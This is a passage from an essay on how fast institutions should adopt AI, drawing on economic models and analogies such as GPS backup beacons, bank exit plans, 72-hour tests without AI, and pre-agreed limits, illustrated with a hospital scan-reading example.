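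The economist Joshua Gans objects that people may have to use a technology to discover its harms. In the model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), the chance of detecting a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of society that has adopted by then. If nobody adopts, nobody learns anything. Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory, and asks how the prospect of learning changes the best pace in the first period:

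| | People can undo adoption | People cannot undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| They learn by using the technology | Faster | Slower if it already looks worthwhile, often faster if it does not |
| They learn without using it | No change | Slower if it already looks worthwhile, otherwise no change |

The hospital's payoffs illustrate the size of these effects. Suppose AI yields 10 per period if it is safe and −40 if it is harmful, this time in both periods. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile up to a 20% probability of harm. If people learn by using AI and can undo adoption, full adoption is worthwhile up to 33%, because they can stop after a bad first period. If they can't undo it, learning favours partial adoption. At a 15% probability of harm, the best first step is to adopt AI in about 70% of hospitals rather than all of them. At 22%, it is to adopt in about 44% rather than none.

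The choice between the two papers therefore depends on whether harms come to light without widespread use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they do, mainly for simplicity, but accept that early use might teach people something. Environmental economists had the same argument in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann granted that an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but pointed out that biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. They added that the amount of use needed to learn also matters, because if a few exploratory wells can show whether there is oil, nobody needs to develop the whole coast to find out.

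For dependence on AI, the answer probably varies by harm. Wider use reveals rare errors sooner, which supports Gans, but it doesn't do the same for lost skills. Twenty hospitals followed for ten years would reveal lost skills about as well as two hundred, which supports a long, small trial. The hardest case is the shrinking of a country's whole pool of radiologists. A small trial cannot reproduce this because its hospitals can still borrow staff from hospitals outside the trial. By the time wide adoption revealed the harm, the radiologists needed as a fallback would already be gone.

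A working fallback makes the dispute less important because it makes adoption easier to undo. In Gans's table, it moves a society from the right-hand column to the left. It has a similar effect in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. By their formula, if one sector in ten would be stuck instead of one in two, the slower-growing technology should reach full adoption after about 22 years instead of 43. So people who want to adopt AI quickly have a reason of their own to pay for fallbacks. But if people trust a fallback that would not work, they will adopt AI faster than is safe.

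### Choices that are cheap to correct

The measures below keep different things possible, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Measure | What it preserves | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable choices | The ability to change course | Less efficient contracts and systems | Mostly arguments |
| Backup navigation beacons | A safe landing without GPS | Stations that few flights need | Real failures of GPS |
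| Exit plans | The ability to change supplier | Planning, testing and spare contracts | Few real exits |
| 72-hour tests | Essential work without AI | Practised staff and slower days | Cyberattacks, but hardly any tests with AI |
| Limits agreed in advance | A decision made before the pressure builds | Lost benefits if the limit is too strict | Mixed, and from other fields |

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to favour decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes these as decisions whose mistakes do little damage and are quick and cheap to find and fix. The hospital could sign a contract for two years instead of ten, store its scans in a format that other products can read, and freeze the posts of retired radiologists instead of abolishing them.

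Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists more of Collingridge's advice, including keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. They find that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but rarely discuss his remedies in depth. Gans similarly argues that governments should fund AI designs that the market neglects, because otherwise the dominant design may be too far ahead for anyone to switch when harm appears. He cites Bryan's research on nuclear power, where military requirements shaped the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did.

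Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. Croy objects that people can't know how much flexibility to pay for. In 1908, carmakers could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, let alone the damage the pollution would do, so advice to choose the most correctable car would have been useless. A less flexible solution may also be better when a problem is urgent. Croy would settle for making sure that at least some of the options under development are correctable.

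His objection also applies to the worked example, since nobody can measure p precisely. But the board only has to judge whether p is above or below 7.5%, which is easier than estimating it. The board also knows more than the carmakers did, because aviation and medicine have already shown how supervision and unused skills can fail. Croy himself notes that people in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car much better than earlier generations could predict those of the first cars.

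### Beacons for a day without GPS

Aviation has a fallback of this kind for satellite navigation. Most aircraft in the United States can navigate by GPS, and the FAA has been closing many of the radio beacons that pilots used before it. It plans to keep just under 600 of about 900. These should allow an aircraft that loses GPS anywhere over the mainland to find an airport within 100 nautical miles where it can land without GPS. The remaining network is meant to provide for safe landings, which takes far fewer beacons than maintaining normal traffic.

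Some evidence suggests that such backups work. In January 2022, a stray transmission disrupted GPS around Denver for more than 33 hours. Pilots and controllers used other means of navigation, and there was no accident. In Tartu, Estonia, by contrast, landings depended on GPS. After interference forced two Finnair flights to turn back in April 2024, the airline stopped flying there for about a month, until the airport introduced an approach that worked without GPS.

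Rebuilding a backup can be harder than keeping one. In 2010, to save about 36 million dollars a year, the US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a network of ground transmitters that ships and aircraft had used for decades. Eight years later, Congress ordered a new land-based backup for GPS time signals to be ready within two years, but the deadline passed without one. The shutdown had removed an option that the government later wanted back, though there was some case for it because the old transmitters would have needed modernising anyway.

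### Plans for leaving a supplier

Banks already have to plan for the loss of important technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for services that support critical functions. They must test these plans and show how they would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting their business. European regulators also supervise the suppliers on which many firms depend. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer.

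British rules that took effect in the same month as DORA let regulators impose tests and reporting duties directly on critical suppliers. But the rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

Exit plans need testing because even a planned exit can go wrong. The British bank TSB spent more than two years preparing to leave the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. When it moved its customers' data in April 2018, up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. TSB needed until December to return to normal, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. TSB had chosen the date itself, and its old supplier was cooperating. A bank would have neither advantage if its AI supplier failed or had to withdraw its model overnight.

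Exit plans also mostly protect against the loss of one supplier. A bank can meet the requirement by planning to move from one AI model to another, as the Pentagon did. Regulators could close this gap by requiring firms to plan for one exit in which no comparable AI is available. For a trivial service, the plan might be to stop offering it. For payments or fraud checks, the bank would have to name the people who would do the work.

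### Seventy-two hours without AI

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed testing whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI. In one version, written for chemical plants, operators would have to bring a unit under stable manual control within a set time, such as 30 minutes. The plant would record their errors and how many staff had taken part in drills. Operators would have the authority to switch the AI off when agreed warning signs appeared. It would then return only as an adviser until the plant had found the cause of the failure.

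The scan reader's hospital would fail such a test. In three days it produces 3,600 scans, of which 1,080 are urgent. Its six practised radiologists can read 900, so 180 urgent scans would go unread. Eight could read 1,200, so the board would learn that it has to retrain two people, which is much more useful than an estimate of its distance from a tipping point.

To avoid harming patients, the hospital could leave the machine running in the background during the test, with one doctor checking its results and intervening only if the readers had missed something dangerous. The main drawbacks would be slower work and the hours that staff need to stay in practice. Even after a successful test, the 2,520 non-urgent scans would still be unread. Passing therefore shows that the hospital can cope with a short AI failure, but not that it could work without AI for a year.

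The proposal rests on hypothetical exercises, but cyberattacks have forced companies to do something similar. When criminals locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, the company kept much of its production going by hand, and some retired workers came back to help. The attack still cost it tens of millions of dollars. If the attack had come ten years later, those workers might not have been available, and nobody would have noticed that loss until the company needed them.

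A fallback decays unless people use it. In Park and colleagues' model, compulsory practice slows the loss of skill, but the FAA's advice to fly by hand shows how easily organisations put off practice that is only recommended. A test of the fallback also loses its value if everyone knows which weekend it will take place and prepares for it. Inspectors could choose the date and the hospital department at short notice, provided they were ready to stop the test if patients were at risk.

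### Limits agreed in advance

People can also decide before a crisis what they will do if a measurement crosses a set line. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples of what to prohibit include AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of them. The accord between President Trump and six AI companies covers controls and audits rather than prohibited uses.

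A red line on systems that people cannot shut down would preserve their ability to turn a system off, but not their ability to cope without it. To protect that as well, the limit would have to apply to the fallback, which at the hospital is the staff who can read scans without the system. The hospital needs readers for 360 urgent scans a day, so its board could have agreed at the time of purchase to fill the next vacancy whenever capacity fell below 480. The third retirement, which reduced capacity from 500 to 450, would have triggered the rule, and one replacement would have brought capacity back above 480.

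Limits on what AI can do also become harder to enforce as AI becomes cheaper to build, because more people can then build it and it is harder to stop them all. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least 4.6 million dollars in 2020. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. A requirement that hospitals keep practised readers avoids this problem because it applies regardless of who built the AI.

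People who agree on a limit may relax it when it begins to hurt them. In 2003, France and Germany were exceeding the EU's limit for budget deficits, 3% of national output, and the finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. American stock exchanges have kept to their limits better. They stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and did so four times in March 2020. The halt is automatic and short, and it affects everyone, so nobody had to persuade a powerful member to accept it.

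Even an automatic limit can be badly chosen. China introduced a similar rule for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, because it seemed to make investors rush to sell before trading stopped. A strict limit on AI use could likewise lead companies to adopt as much AI as possible just before the limit took effect. It is probably safer to start with a small obligation, such as filling one post, and leave drastic measures for later. If circumstances change, an independent body could adjust the limit after publishing its reasons, so that the hospital's board does not decide alone whether its own limit still applies.

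### Competitors who do without a fallback

None of these measures removes the pressure on a careful organisation whose competitors save money by going without them. In the worked example with p at 10%, the fallback is the better choice on average, but nine times out of ten the machine stays safe, leaving the careful hospital with 17 million and its reckless neighbour with 20 million. The careful hospital's board will then have to explain the missing 3 million, and a private clinic in the same position might lose its investors before the danger appeared.

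Regulators can reduce the pressure by making everyone pay for a fallback, as they do with pilots' training. They can also reward firms that have one. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a tax equal to the expected damage that a firm's use of the technology would do to others. The tax is proportional to the probability that the firm could not switch back, so a tested fallback that reduced this probability from 50% to 10% would cut the firm's tax by 80%. Regulators could only roughly estimate the damage in each sector, but even a crude discount would give firms a reason to pass a 72-hour test.

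A national rule works best for organisations that compete mainly with others under the same law, such as hospitals, schools and courts. It works less well for banks, software companies and armies, whose rivals may be abroad. Those organisations would need international agreements, or have to keep fallbacks only for the few functions they cannot do without, as the US Navy did with the sextant.
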